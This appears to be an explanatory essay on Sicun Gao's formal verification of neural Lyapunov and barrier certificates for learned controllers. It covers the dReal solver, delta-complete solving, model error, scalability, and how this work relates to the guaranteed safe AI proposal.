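# What Sicun Gao's verification work implies for provably safe learned AI systems

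## Proofs for learned controllers and the idea of guaranteed safe AI

Sicun Gao is a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who works on proving that automatic control systems behave as their designers intend. A control system measures the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a swinging arm, and chooses an action in response. Engineers used to derive the rule that maps states to actions by hand, but increasingly they fit it by training, which produces a learned controller. Gao and his collaborators write software that searches for a mathematical proof that such a controller does its job, or for a state in which it fails.

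Another group of researchers wants proofs of a similar form for AI systems in general, an idea they call guaranteed safe AI. How far Gao's results support that proposal depends on what he proves, what he assumes and how large a system his proofs can cover.

Gao trained in logic before working on control. He completed a PhD in logic at Carnegie Mellon University in 2012 under Edmund Clarke and Jeremy Avigad, then held a postdoctoral post at MIT before moving to San Diego in 2017. He leads the development of dReal, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula. dReal handles formulas about real numbers. Groups at NASA and the Toyota Research Institute have used it, according to UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles*.

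In *Descriptive Control Theory*, a research proposal, Gao (2014) wrote that "to engineer a system is, ideally, to prove a theorem." He objected that logic mostly entered engineering late, as a check on finished designs, and wanted the design process itself to produce a derivation of the system's correctness. Machine learning has made this more pressing. An engineer who derives a controller by hand can usually explain why each term is in it, but training a controller produces a list of fitted numbers. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control*, Gao wrote that designers of learned controllers "can no longer say 'because I just know'".

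### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The objects of these proofs are controlled dynamical systems, which engineers write as differential equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f_u(x),\qquad x(0)=x_0 .$$

Here $x$ is the list of state variables, $u$ is the controller, and $f_u$ gives the rate of change of every variable once the controller has chosen its action. For an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright, $x$ consists of the pole's angle and its angular velocity. The target state is by convention the origin, $x=0$, and the system stays there if it starts there.

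Solving such equations for every possible starting state is usually hopeless. A method of Aleksandr Lyapunov's, more than a century old, avoids the need. The engineer looks for a function $V$ that assigns a single number to each state, much as energy does, and works out how that number changes as the system moves. The chain rule gives the rate, which control theorists call the Lie derivative:

$$\dot V(x)=\sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\,[f_u]_i(x).$$

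Computing it takes only the current state and the equations, not a trajectory. $V$ is a Lyapunov function on a domain $D$ around the origin if

$$V(0)=0,\quad\text{and}\quad V(x)>0,\;\; \dot V(x)<0 \quad\text{for every other } x \text{ in } D.$$

If such a $V$ exists, the system is asymptotically stable. This means that for any distance $\varepsilon$, however small, trajectories that start close enough to the origin stay within $\varepsilon$ of it and converge to it.

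In a one-dimensional example, the system $dx/dt = x+u$ moves away from zero when nothing acts on it. The controller $u=-2x$ changes it to $dx/dt=-x$. For $V(x)=x^2$, $\dot V(x)=2x\cdot(-x)=-2x^2$, which is negative everywhere except at zero. This completes the proof that the controller drives the system to zero. $V$ is the certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties prove something about a system.

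Barrier functions are certificates for a different property, that the system never enters a forbidden set of states. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, start from a function $h$ and the set $C$ of states where $h(x)\le 0$. The set must contain every permitted starting state and no unsafe one. The condition on $h$ is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\le -\alpha(h(x)),$$

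where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, often just a positive multiple of $h$. On the boundary of $C$ the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ cannot rise there and no trajectory that starts inside can get out. A trajectory that starts outside $C$ drifts towards it, because there the condition forces $h$ to fall.

A Lyapunov function alone does not prove safety, because its conditions hold only inside $D$ and a trajectory can leave $D$ while $V$ is still falling. Suppose $D$ is a disc of radius 6 and $V(x)=x_1^2+4x_2^2$. A system that starts at $(0,5)$ has $V=100$. It may drift to about $(5.2,3)$, on the edge of the disc, where $V$ is about 63. Every condition has held along the way, but the system is about to enter a region where nobody has checked them. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) note in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that a stable system can deviate arbitrarily far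 before it comes back.

A region of attraction closes this gap. One such region is the set of states with $V(x)\le\beta$, where $\beta$ is small enough that the whole set lies inside $D$. In the example, the largest such $\beta$ is 36, which gives an ellipse reaching 6 units along one axis and 3 along the other. A trajectory can leave the ellipse only if $V$ increases, and $V$ never increases along trajectories in $D$, so a system that starts in the ellipse stays there and returns to the target. The function $V-\beta$ therefore acts as a barrier for each such $\beta$, which is why, as Dawson and colleagues note, every Lyapunov function gives a family of barrier functions.

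### Learning a controller together with its proof

Checking a certificate is easier than finding one. For much of the method's history, engineers designed Lyapunov functions by hand, one system at a time, relying on intuition and luck. A later technique uses a convex optimiser to search among polynomials that are sums of squares, and so can never be negative. This works only for systems with polynomial equations, and it scales poorly with the number of state variables. Some very simple stable systems also have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

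Gao's answer was to make $V$ a neural network. In the abstract of a 2023 seminar, *Towards Rigorous Use of Neural Networks in Nonlinear Control*, he argues that certificates for neural controllers must themselves be neural networks to capture how nonlinear these systems are. His slides state the task as $\exists V\,\exists g\,\forall x\;\Phi_f(V,g,x)$, which means finding a certificate $V$ and a controller $g$ such that the required conditions $\Phi_f$ hold at every state $x$. Gradient descent is good at finding candidates for $V$ and $g$ but cannot prove that the conditions hold at every state. A solver can prove this but is poor at finding candidates, so the method that Chang and colleagues first presented in 2019 alternates between the two.

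The first component, the learner, starts with a network for $V$ with random weights $w$. The network uses the smooth function tanh in its layers, because the Lie derivative has to exist everywhere. The controller does not start at random. Its initial setting is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that engineers compute by treating the system as linear near the target. The learner then adjusts network and controller together to reduce a quantity called the Lyapunov risk:

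$$L_\rho(w,u)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho(D)}\Big(\max(0,-V_w(x))+\max(0,\dot V_w(x))+V_w(0)^2\Big).$$

The first term penalises states where $V$ is negative, the second penalises states where $V$ rises, and the third penalises a nonzero value at the target. The expectation is over states drawn from $D$ with distribution $\rho$, but in practice the learner averages over a finite sample.

Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so do some other functions. A function can have zero risk on a finite sample and still violate the Lyapunov conditions between the sampled points. The function that equals zero everywhere proves nothing about stability, yet it has zero risk however many points are sampled.

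So the second component, the falsifier, takes the candidate pair and searches the whole domain for a state that breaks the conditions. It gives dReal the formula

$$\Phi_\varepsilon(x):\quad \Big(\sum_i x_i^2\ge\varepsilon\Big)\;\wedge\;\big(V(x)\le 0\;\vee\;\dot V(x)\ge 0\big),$$

which is true of exactly those states that lie outside a small ball around the target and violate a condition. (Very near the target all the quantities approach zero and numerical error swamps them.) If dReal reports a violating state, that state joins the training data and the learner goes back to work. The reported state may be a false alarm, since the solver works to a numerical tolerance, but a false alarm only adds one more training point. The solver does not err in the other direction. When it reports that the formula has no solution, no violating state exists, and the loop ends with a proof.

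The loop is not guaranteed to end. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) use a very similar loop in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* and say that they cannot guarantee termination in general. A run that never finishes is therefore no evidence that the system is unstable, since the network may have been too small or the training unlucky.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* uses a neural network as the certificate, but the controller in its experiments is almost always linear. Most of the difficulty for the solver comes from the network and the nonlinear physics. The result is still a learned controller with a proof, but it is far from a proof about a large neural policy.

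The division of labour also allows any learner to be used, because the check does not depend on what produced the candidate. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificates, and an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean checks them.

### What the pendulum experiment proved

The inverted pendulum, with two state variables and one control input, is the clearest of the paper's four examples. Starting from 500 sampled states, the procedure found a neural Lyapunov function, and dReal verified its conditions for all states of norm up to 6, except those in the small ball at the centre. For comparison, Chang and colleagues report that sum-of-squares methods gave an elliptical region of attraction with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2.

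The disc of radius 6 is the domain where the conditions hold, while the ellipse is a region of attraction, so comparing their areas (about 113 and 1.65) overstates the new method's gain, at nearly seventyfold. The neural function's own region of attraction is its largest level set that fits inside the disc, and it can be a good deal smaller than the disc. When the paper compares regions of attraction, it does so against the LQR controller, and the gain for the pendulum is threefold, which is a solid but much smaller improvement.

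The pendulum was the only example in which the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's complete check, yet the paper's plots show many trajectories escaping from the region that this function was supposed to define. The same distinction may explain this, because the function can satisfy the conditions on some domain even if the plotted region is not a level set lying wholly inside that domain.

Because the size of the region matters so much in practice, the paper also lets the user train for it by adding a term to the risk, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(\lVert x_i\rVert-\alpha V_w(x_i)\right)$, where $\alpha$ is an adjustable constant and $N$ is the number of samples. The term controls how fast $V$ grows with distance from the target. This changes the shape of the level sets, which can let a larger one fit into the domain.

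Excluding the ball also weakens the guarantee. Abate and colleagues point out that a function valid only outside such a ball proves "practical" rather than asymptotic stability. The proof shows that the system gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the broader proposal its name. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. They start from the fact that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Gao's loop needs a falsifier for the same reason, since a learner that has driven the Lyapunov risk to zero on 500 sampled states may still fail on states that were not sampled.

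In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which rests on three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier is the procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

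The word "quantitative" leaves room for more than outright proof. A bound on the probability of harm would count, and so, in some cases, would an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
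| 3 | Test templates that a program fills in at random |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool keeps changing its inputs in response to the system's outputs, to provoke a failure |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing |
| 8 | Level 7 with a bound on how much a finite run has left uncovered |
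| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes a proof that the probability is zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

The pendulum fits this scheme easily. Its equations of motion are the world model, stability within a stated region is the specification, and dReal is the verifier. This match is an inference from the two sets of papers, and Gao is not known to have taken any position on guaranteed safe AI. His language is sometimes close to the framework's, though. In the abstract of his 2022 talk, two years before the framework appeared, he called for a shift "from all-or-nothing guarantees to quantitative analysis with risk quantification".

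The two lines of work also share people. Alessandro Abate, who led the 2020 paper on Lyapunov neural networks, co-wrote the framework. Jeannette Wing, another co-author, sat on Gao's thesis committee, according to *Sicun Gao*, a profile by the engineering society IEEE CEDA.

The pendulum proof belongs at level 9 on the verifier scale, because when dReal finds no violating state, the probability of failure is zero relative to the equations. Level 10 looks out of reach, since a person probably couldn't read a solver's case-by-case refutation over a neural network. That matters less than it sounds, because a short program can check a long proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs.

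The stability of a pendulum is easy to specify. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" has a separate scale for specifications, from 0 to 7, and this one is at level 3, a hand-written statement of a limited property. The paper describes writing such specifications as routine in controller design, and contrasts this with stating formally that a chatbot never gives harmful advice.

The world model is harder to place on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale from 0 to 5. They put models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, which seems too high for the pendulum. Level 4 requires a formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, and Chang and colleagues take their equations as given. Level 3, a model that human experts have audited, fits better.

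Two further conditions in the definition barely apply to a pendulum. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, but keeping a pole upright is a goal that needs no deliberation. The world model should also cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For the pendulum, friction, motor limits and sensor delays must either appear in $f_u$ or be too small to matter, and dReal cannot check which is the case.

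## What a proof from the solver does and does not assert

The machine may misbehave even when dReal finds no state that violates the Lyapunov conditions, because the solver calculates with rounded numbers and the equations it checks may describe the machine wrongly. Gao's theory of approximate solving deals with the rounding, but it cannot help with wrong equations because the solver has only the equations to work from.

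A system with one state variable can show both problems. Suppose the controlled system obeys $dx/dt=-x^3$ and the candidate Lyapunov function is $V(x)=x^2$. Then $\dot V(x)=2x\cdot(-x^3)=-2x^4$. The falsifier searches the states between 0.1 and 1 for a violation, meaning an $x$ with $x^2\le 0$ or $-2x^4\ge 0$. There is none. The state closest to a violation is $x=0.1$, where $V$ falls at a rate of only 0.0002.

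### Deciding formulas up to a tolerance

A computer can calculate a quantity such as $\sin(x)$ to any number of digits, but this cannot prove that the quantity is exactly zero, because the next digit might not be zero. Algebraic methods avoid this problem for formulas built only from polynomials, but they require a lot of computation. If formulas can also contain sine, no algorithm can decide all of them.

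Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, changed the question. They relax every numerical condition by a small positive number $\delta$, so that $f=0$ becomes $|f|\le\delta$ and $f\ge 0$ becomes $f\ge-\delta$. The relaxed formula is the delta-weakening of the original. A delta-complete solver must return one of two answers:

- "unsat": the exact formula has no solution.
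- "delta-sat": the delta-weakening has a solution.

If both are true, the solver may return either. Gao and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always answer this question, for any positive $\delta$, as long as every variable stays within fixed bounds and a computer can approximate every function to any precision. Such functions include polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and the solutions of a wide class of differential equations.

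The proof uses a grid of points so fine that no function changes by more than $\delta/4$ between any state and the nearest grid point. The algorithm evaluates the functions at each point with an error below $\delta/8$. If some point comes within, say, $\delta/2$ of satisfying the formula, it satisfies the delta-weakening. If none does, no state between the points can satisfy the exact formula either. For the example with $\delta=0.0001$, the grid needs about 300,000 points.

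dReal works with intervals instead. It takes a whole box of states, calculates bounds on each function over the box, and discards the box if the bounds rule out a solution. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again. The bounds allow for rounding errors, and a positive $\delta$ guarantees that the splitting stops, as Zufferey (2016), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal*, explains. In the example, $-2x^4$ lies between $-2$ and $-0.0002$ on the whole interval, so a single step is enough. Neural networks are harder, because the same variable appears many times in the formula and simple interval bounds treat each appearance as independent. For $x-x$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, they give a range from $-1$ to 1 instead of zero. Tightening such bounds takes many splits.

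With $\delta=0.01$, every $x$ between 0.1 and about 0.27 satisfies the weakened condition $-2x^4\ge-0.01$. A delta-complete solver may therefore report a spurious violation there, or it may answer "unsat", as the interval calculation does. With $\delta=0.0001$, the weakened condition holds only for $x$ below 0.085, which is outside the interval, so the solver must answer "unsat".

Only "delta-sat" can be spurious, so the falsifier may raise false alarms but never misses a violation. Chang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 in their experiments and point out that this choice does not affect the result's validity. A smaller $\delta$ only reduces false alarms.

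"Unsat" at $\delta=0.01$ means that $V$ falls, but possibly at a rate well below 0.01, such as 0.0002. The tolerance is therefore not a safety margin, and an engineer who wants one has to write it into the formula.

A false alarm in a safety check can still be informative. Gao and colleagues note that "delta-sat" means some perturbation no larger than $\delta$ would make the system unsafe, and that a system so close to failure is hardly safe in practice.

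The roles of the two answers are reversed when the solver must also find the certificate. In *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) gave the solver problems of the form "find parameters such that the conditions hold at every state". When the solver succeeds, it returns "delta-sat", which guarantees only that the function it found meets the conditions up to $\delta$. The negative answer, that no parameters work, is exact.

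A spurious counterexample is harmless in the learner's loop, but it can cause errors in the algorithm of Kong and colleagues, which uses counterexamples to rule out bad parameters. A spurious one rules out nothing, so the solver can accept parameters that fail even the weakened conditions. The remedy is to require that a counterexample violate the condition by a minimum amount. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the inner search can look for violations of at least 0.005 with a tolerance of 0.001. Any counterexample it finds then violates the condition by at least 0.004. If it finds none, the conditions hold to within 0.005, which is less than the permitted 0.01.

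All of this assumes that the solver implements the theory correctly. A bug in dReal, or in the numerical libraries it calls, could make it miss a violation and answer "unsat". In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) therefore translated the solver's steps into a logical proof that a separate program checks. In the example, the proof needs one step, the interval bound. In general, it must justify discarding each box. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it does not search for the right splits.

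Gao and colleagues applied the method to inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Validating numerical calculations had been the hardest computational part of that proof. Chang and colleagues rely on dReal's answers and do not report separately checked proofs for their controllers.

### The ball around the target

The interval in the example starts at 0.1 because the conditions break down near zero. At $x=0$ both $V$ and $\dot V$ are zero, so the violation formula is true there. Excluding that single point is not enough, because with $\delta=0.0001$ every state within about 0.084 of the target still satisfies the weakened formula. A smaller tolerance helps little, because $\dot V$ is so flat near the target that shrinking this zone tenfold requires a $\delta$ ten thousand times smaller.

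Chang and colleagues excluded a ball of radius 0.5 during training, then rechecked the finished functions with smaller balls excluded, of radius 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the other three systems. They regard disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant. This is easy to accept for the pendulum, whose verified domain has radius 6, but less easy for the two-link robot, whose domain has radius 0.5, because the ball reaches a fifth of the way to the edge.

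Their paper says in one sentence that the team "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" for the robot and the ducted fan, a model of a landing aircraft with six state variables. They did this after learning had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Relaxing the Lyapunov conditions makes them easier to pass, whereas the delta-weakening errs on the safe side by making violations easier to report. For these two systems, "unsat" therefore proves only the relaxed conditions. If the requirement were $\dot V<0.001$, for instance, the system $dx/dt=0.0001x$ would pass with $V=x^2$ for all states between $-1$ and 1, although it drifts away from the target. The paper refers readers to its website for the effect of the relaxation. Only the pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables, passed the conditions as stated.

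Gao and another group of collaborators published a more principled repair in the same year. They replaced stability with "$\varepsilon$-stability", which allows the system to do anything, such as oscillate, within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target. To prove it they use two balls around the target, the outer one of radius $\varepsilon$, and require three numbers $a>b>0$ and $c>0$ such that

- $V\ge a$ everywhere outside the outer ball,
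- $V\le b$ everywhere inside the inner ball,
- $\dot V\le -c$ everywhere outside the inner ball.

A trajectory that starts in the inner ball can never leave the outer one. To leave, it would have to cross the space between the balls while $V$ rose from at most $b$ to at least $a$, but $V$ only falls there. In the example, radii of 0.1 and 0.2 work, with $a=0.04$, $b=0.01$ and $c=0.0002$.

Every condition has some slack, so small numerical errors cannot invalidate it. Gao and his collaborators proved that if a function meets the conditions, every delta-complete solver will confirm this once $\delta$ is small enough. The gap between $a$ and $b$ also limits how far the state can stray after it leaves the excluded ball, which the formula in *Neural Lyapunov Control* does not check.

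They treated barrier functions similarly. The usual condition applies on a boundary of zero thickness, where any error matters. Their condition requires the barrier function to fall at a definite rate on a surface slightly inside the boundary, which leaves a strip to absorb errors. A second version lets trajectories cross the inner surface if they return within a fixed time, but it requires the solver to integrate the equations of motion.

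With these rules, dReal verified an oscillator down to a ball of radius $10^{-12}$ and a barrier function for a four-variable model of fuel control in a car engine. For a pendulum, the team set $\delta$ to $10^{-50}$. The certificates were polynomials fitted using simulations, so these results do not repair those for neural certificates.

*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) proves a parallel result for hybrid systems, in which a controller acts in discrete steps while the physics runs continuously. If every step robustly preserves the required condition, then a proof of safety exists in a logic designed for such systems. "Robustly" needs a careful definition. A natural one, that trajectories starting anywhere in a set, including its edge, must stay strictly inside it, fails because a state that starts on the edge is still there at time zero.

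### When the equations are wrong

Suppose the real system has a small constant push that the engineer missed, so that $dx/dt=-x^3+0.008$. It comes to rest at $x=0.2$, where $x^3=0.008$, instead of at 0, and $V$ rises over time everywhere between those two points. The proof about $-x^3$ is still correct. Shrinking $\delta$ does not help, because the missing term is not in the formula.

One remedy is to put the possible error into the formula. Let $d$ be any disturbance between $-0.008$ and $0.008$. The solver then checks whether any combination of $x$ and $d$ gives a violation in the system $dx/dt=-x^3+d$. The original interval now contains a genuine violation, because $V$ rises at a rate of 0.0014 at $x=0.1$ and $d=0.008$. If the interval starts at 0.25 instead, $V$ falls at a rate of at least 0.0038 and the answer is "unsat". By symmetry the same holds for negative states. The real system,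 started within 1 of the target, therefore ends up within 0.25 of it. This weaker guarantee holds provided that 0.008 is the largest disturbance, which the solver cannot confirm.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, derive an error bound from data. One neural network learns the dynamics, and a second supplies the Lyapunov function and the controller. The solver then checks that $V$ falls at a rate of at least $m$ under the learned dynamics, where

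$$m> G\,(K_f\,r+e+K_\varphi\,r).$$

Here $e$ is the largest error of the learned dynamics at any sample, and $r$ is the greatest distance from any state and input to the nearest sample. $K_f$ and $K_\varphi$ limit how quickly the true and the learned dynamics can change with distance. The bracket therefore bounds the error everywhere, and multiplying it by $G$, the steepest slope of $V$, bounds the resulting error in $\dot V$. For a path-following vehicle, the values were $K_f=45$, $K_\varphi=108$, $r=0.0001$, $e=0.007$ and $G=4.43$. The right-hand side is then 0.099, so a margin of 0.1 was just enough.

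A uniform margin is simple but somewhat stricter than necessary. In the example, a slope of up to 2 and an error of 0.008 require a margin of 0.016, and $V$ falls that fast only beyond $x=0.3$. Checking the disturbance at each state instead works everywhere beyond $x=0.2$.

The assumptions are the more serious limitation. Zhou and colleagues must know $K_f$ in advance, even though it is a property of the unknown system. They need $K_f$ to rule out a sudden change between two samples, but no finite set of samples can establish $K_f$. The samples must be dense. An oscillator with two state variables required 9 million. The method also assumes that the linear approximation at the target is known and that the excluded ball lies inside a region where a standard linear controller already works.

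*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) needs far less data because it assumes more about the form of the equations. The engineer supplies a list of functions, such as $x_2$, $\sin x_1$ and $u$, and the true dynamics must be a weighted combination of them. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, linear algebra gives the weights. If they contain errors of limited size, many sets of weights fit the data, and dReal checks an inequality which implies that $V$ falls for all of them. For an inverted pendulum, 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 were enough. More samples make the certificate harder to find because the assumed bound on the total error grows with their number, but Hu and colleagues still found one with 1,000.

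The model can still be wrong if the list of functions omits a term that the true system contains. For example, if the list contains $x^3$ but no constant, no choice of weights produces the missing 0.008, so the certificate does not cover the true system. The method also assumes that errors affect only the measurements used for fitting and that nothing disturbs the machine in operation.

Unlike Chang's team, Hu and colleagues also argue that the system converges inside the excluded ball. Close to the target, a linear approximation dominates, and if the curvature of the dynamics is bounded, a formula gives a radius within which the system must converge. The excluded ball has to be smaller than that radius. But they estimate the curvature by taking the largest value at densely drawn sample points, which doesn't prove a bound. The argument would fail if the estimate were too low by a factor of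 about four for the pendulum, or about 1.5 for a magnetic levitation system. The functions are known explicitly, so a solver could probably prove a bound.

### Sampling in place of proof

Gao's later work goes further and does without a model of the dynamics. In his 2022 slides, he describes "almost-Lyapunov critics", which train a controller by trial and error. The critic, the part of the learning system that scores the controller's behaviour, fits a temporary neural Lyapunov function. The algorithm then freezes this function, adjusts the controller so that the function's value falls faster, and repeats.

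Another project in the slides learns a barrier function for an already trained controller, using a simulator as a black box. Counterexamples feed back into the training, much as in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, but the final check in both projects from the slides uses samples instead of an exhaustive search. In 2025 Gao's group moved on to estimating barriers from offline data, which is recorded in advance, so the learner cannot run new trials where the data are thin.

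A check on random samples supports a statistical claim. If 10,000 independently drawn states show no violation, one can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 10,000 states violate the conditions. The proportion of violating states can be a poor guide to how trajectories behave. In the example with the missing push, the violating states make up a tenth of the interval from $-1$ to 1, yet every trajectory ends at the edge of that region.

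For the barrier functions, Gao combines sampling with an analysis of how much a neural network's output can change near each sample. This analysis can extend the network's part of a result from a sampled state to nearby states, but it does not bound the simulator's behaviour between samples. That would again require a constant like $K_f$.

Sampling can use a detailed simulator that includes friction, delays and collisions, which would be very hard to write into a formula for dReal. The result no longer belongs at level 9 of the verifier scale, but it may be about a system much closer to the real one. The simulator is still a model, though, and the slides list the step from simulation to the real machine among the open questions.

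## How large a system can be verified

The controllers that Gao's team has verified run machines with only a few state variables. Each added variable enlarges the set of states in which the solver must rule out a violation, usually by a large factor.

### Why the cost grows

A grid with 100 points along each axis has $10^4$ points for a pendulum with two state variables and $10^{12}$ for an aircraft model with six. A computer that evaluates a million points a second would finish the first grid in a hundredth of a second and the second in about twelve days. A quadrotor drone that moves freely in space has twelve state variables, and its grid would take the same computer more than 30 billion years.

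Better algorithms avoid most of this work on many problems, but probably not on all of them. Gao and colleagues proved that deciding a formula up to a tolerance is NP-complete when its variables are bounded and it combines functions such as multiplication, exponentials and sines. Many scheduling and routing problems belong to the same class, and no known algorithm is fast on every instance of them. The proof has two halves:

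- If some state satisfies the relaxed formula, a computer can confirm this quickly once it has the state.
- A variable that must equal 0 or 1 can stand for "false" or "true", and a tolerance below 0.5 cannot confuse the two. A fast solver would therefore also solve every satisfiability problem in propositional logic.

A single state is enough evidence to show a violation. But a stability proof needs the answer "unsat", and no known method gives short evidence for that answer in general.

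For formulas that contain the solutions of differential equations, the problem can be PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. Lyapunov functions avoid this extra difficulty because their conditions involve only the rate $\dot V$, not the trajectories.

dReal reduces the work through interval constraint propagation, which shrinks boxes of states as well as discarding them. Suppose a solution must satisfy $x=y^2$, with $x$ between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 0 and 4. If $y$ is above 2, then $y^2$ is above 4, but $x$ is at most 2. The solver can therefore cut the range of $y$ to between 0 and 2 without evaluating a single point. It repeats such cuts with every condition until nothing shrinks any further, and only then splits the box.

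Pruning works well where the conditions hold by a wide margin. Where $\dot V$ is close to zero, or the bounds on it are loose, the solver must keep splitting boxes. Halving a box along every axis produces 4 boxes in two dimensions, 64 in six and 4,096 in twelve, so in the worst case the solver ends up with as many boxes as the grid has points.

### Is a certificate cheap to check?

Chang and colleagues published times for both halves of their 2019 method. The paper prints no unit, but the figures are probably seconds.

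| System | State variables | Hidden units in $V$ | Learning time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 6 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |

The hidden units are those in the network's inner layer. The *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* prints all the weights, and the pendulum's Lyapunov function has just 25 weights.

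Verification time depends on more than the number of variables. The robot has fewer variables and a smaller network than the ducted fan, but its check took nine times as long. A likely reason is that the robot's equations are more complicated. Calculating its accelerations requires inverting a matrix that depends on the angle between its links, while the fan's equations contain the sine and cosine of one angle.

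Checking took less time than learning in all four cases, but it rose from about 2% of learning time for the pendulum to 8% for the robot. These results seem to only partly support a common argument for proof-based safety, that a certificate is easy to check however hard it was to find. The table also includes only runs that succeeded. Replying to the paper's reviewers, Chang and her co-authors said that the method fails when verification takes too long, and that solving time can grow exponentially as the robot gains links. The appendix gives a Lyapunov function for a three-link robot with six state variables, but does not report a time for it.

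The argument is sound for a finished proof, in which every step is written out. A Lyapunov function alone is not such a proof, because someone still has to show that its conditions hold at every state, and that search can take exponentially long. The solver can record its steps so that others don't have to repeat the search, but the record may be enormous.

The 2019 result for the path-following vehicle also has a flaw that more solving time would not fix. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* that the 2019 method does not ensure that the controller holds the system at its target. The vehicle is supposed to drive around a circle, but its published controller sets the steering angle to zero when the vehicle is exactly on course, so the vehicle would go straight and leave the circle.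 The formula that dReal checked omits the requirement that the system stay at the target once it is there. The fan and the robot passed only relaxed conditions, so the pendulum is the only one of the four examples with neither problem.

### Faster verifiers

In July 2024, Gao commented on another group's new method for verifying neural controllers. He said in MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* that "scalability is the key bottleneck" for neural Lyapunov functions. His own group was working on the same problem for barrier functions.

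Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, use networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions. Within each region the same units are active and the network is a linear function. A barrier function has to stop trajectories only at its boundary, so the verifier can skip every region that the boundary does not cross. To find the first region, it follows a line from a safe state to an unsafe one. It then switches one unit at a time on or off to reach the neighbouring regions, until it has covered the whole boundary.

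The verifier first runs a quick test in each region. It solves the exact problem only if that test fails, using dReal if necessary. The boundaries between regions need a separate check because the network has no derivative there.

The number of regions can still grow very large, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty during training that keeps the pattern of active units similar along the boundary. For a six-variable model of one spacecraft approaching another, a weak penalty left about 2,750 boundary regions in a network with two layers of 8 units and about 204,000 in one with two layers of 16. The strongest penalty cut the larger figure to about 14,000. In the smaller networks for the spacecraft model, the strong penalty did not reduce the share of safe states that the barrier covered.

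Barrier functions also allow the controller to be a neural network of any size, because the safety proof does not depend on it. The verifier only has to show that some safe action exists at each boundary state. In operation, a filter replaces the action the controller proposes with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition. But the filter needs correct equations of motion and has to solve an optimisation problem at every moment.

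Li and colleagues verify Lyapunov functions using a tool called alpha-beta-CROWN instead of dReal. The tool uses bound propagation, which bounds the output of each layer above and below by linear functions of the state, over a given box of states, and carries these bounds through to the end of the calculation. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find. If the bounds do not prove the condition, the tool splits the box as dReal does, which is called branch-and-bound. Unlike simple interval bounds, linear bounds keep track of the variables they depend on, so $x-x$ is exactly zero. A graphics processor can also handle thousands of boxes at once.

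| Work | System | State variables | What the verifier proved | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Polynomial test system | 2 | Barrier function, 2 layers of 512 units | 3.3 s | over 3 h |
| Zhang and colleagues | Spacecraft | 6 | Barrier function, 4 layers of 8 units | 60 s | not applicable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear test system | 8 | Barrier function, 4 layers of 16 units | 22 s | over 3 h |
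| Li and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Lyapunov function | 3.6 s | 25 min |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Lyapunov function | 21 h | no result |
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | No trajectory leaves a certain set | 58 h | not reported |

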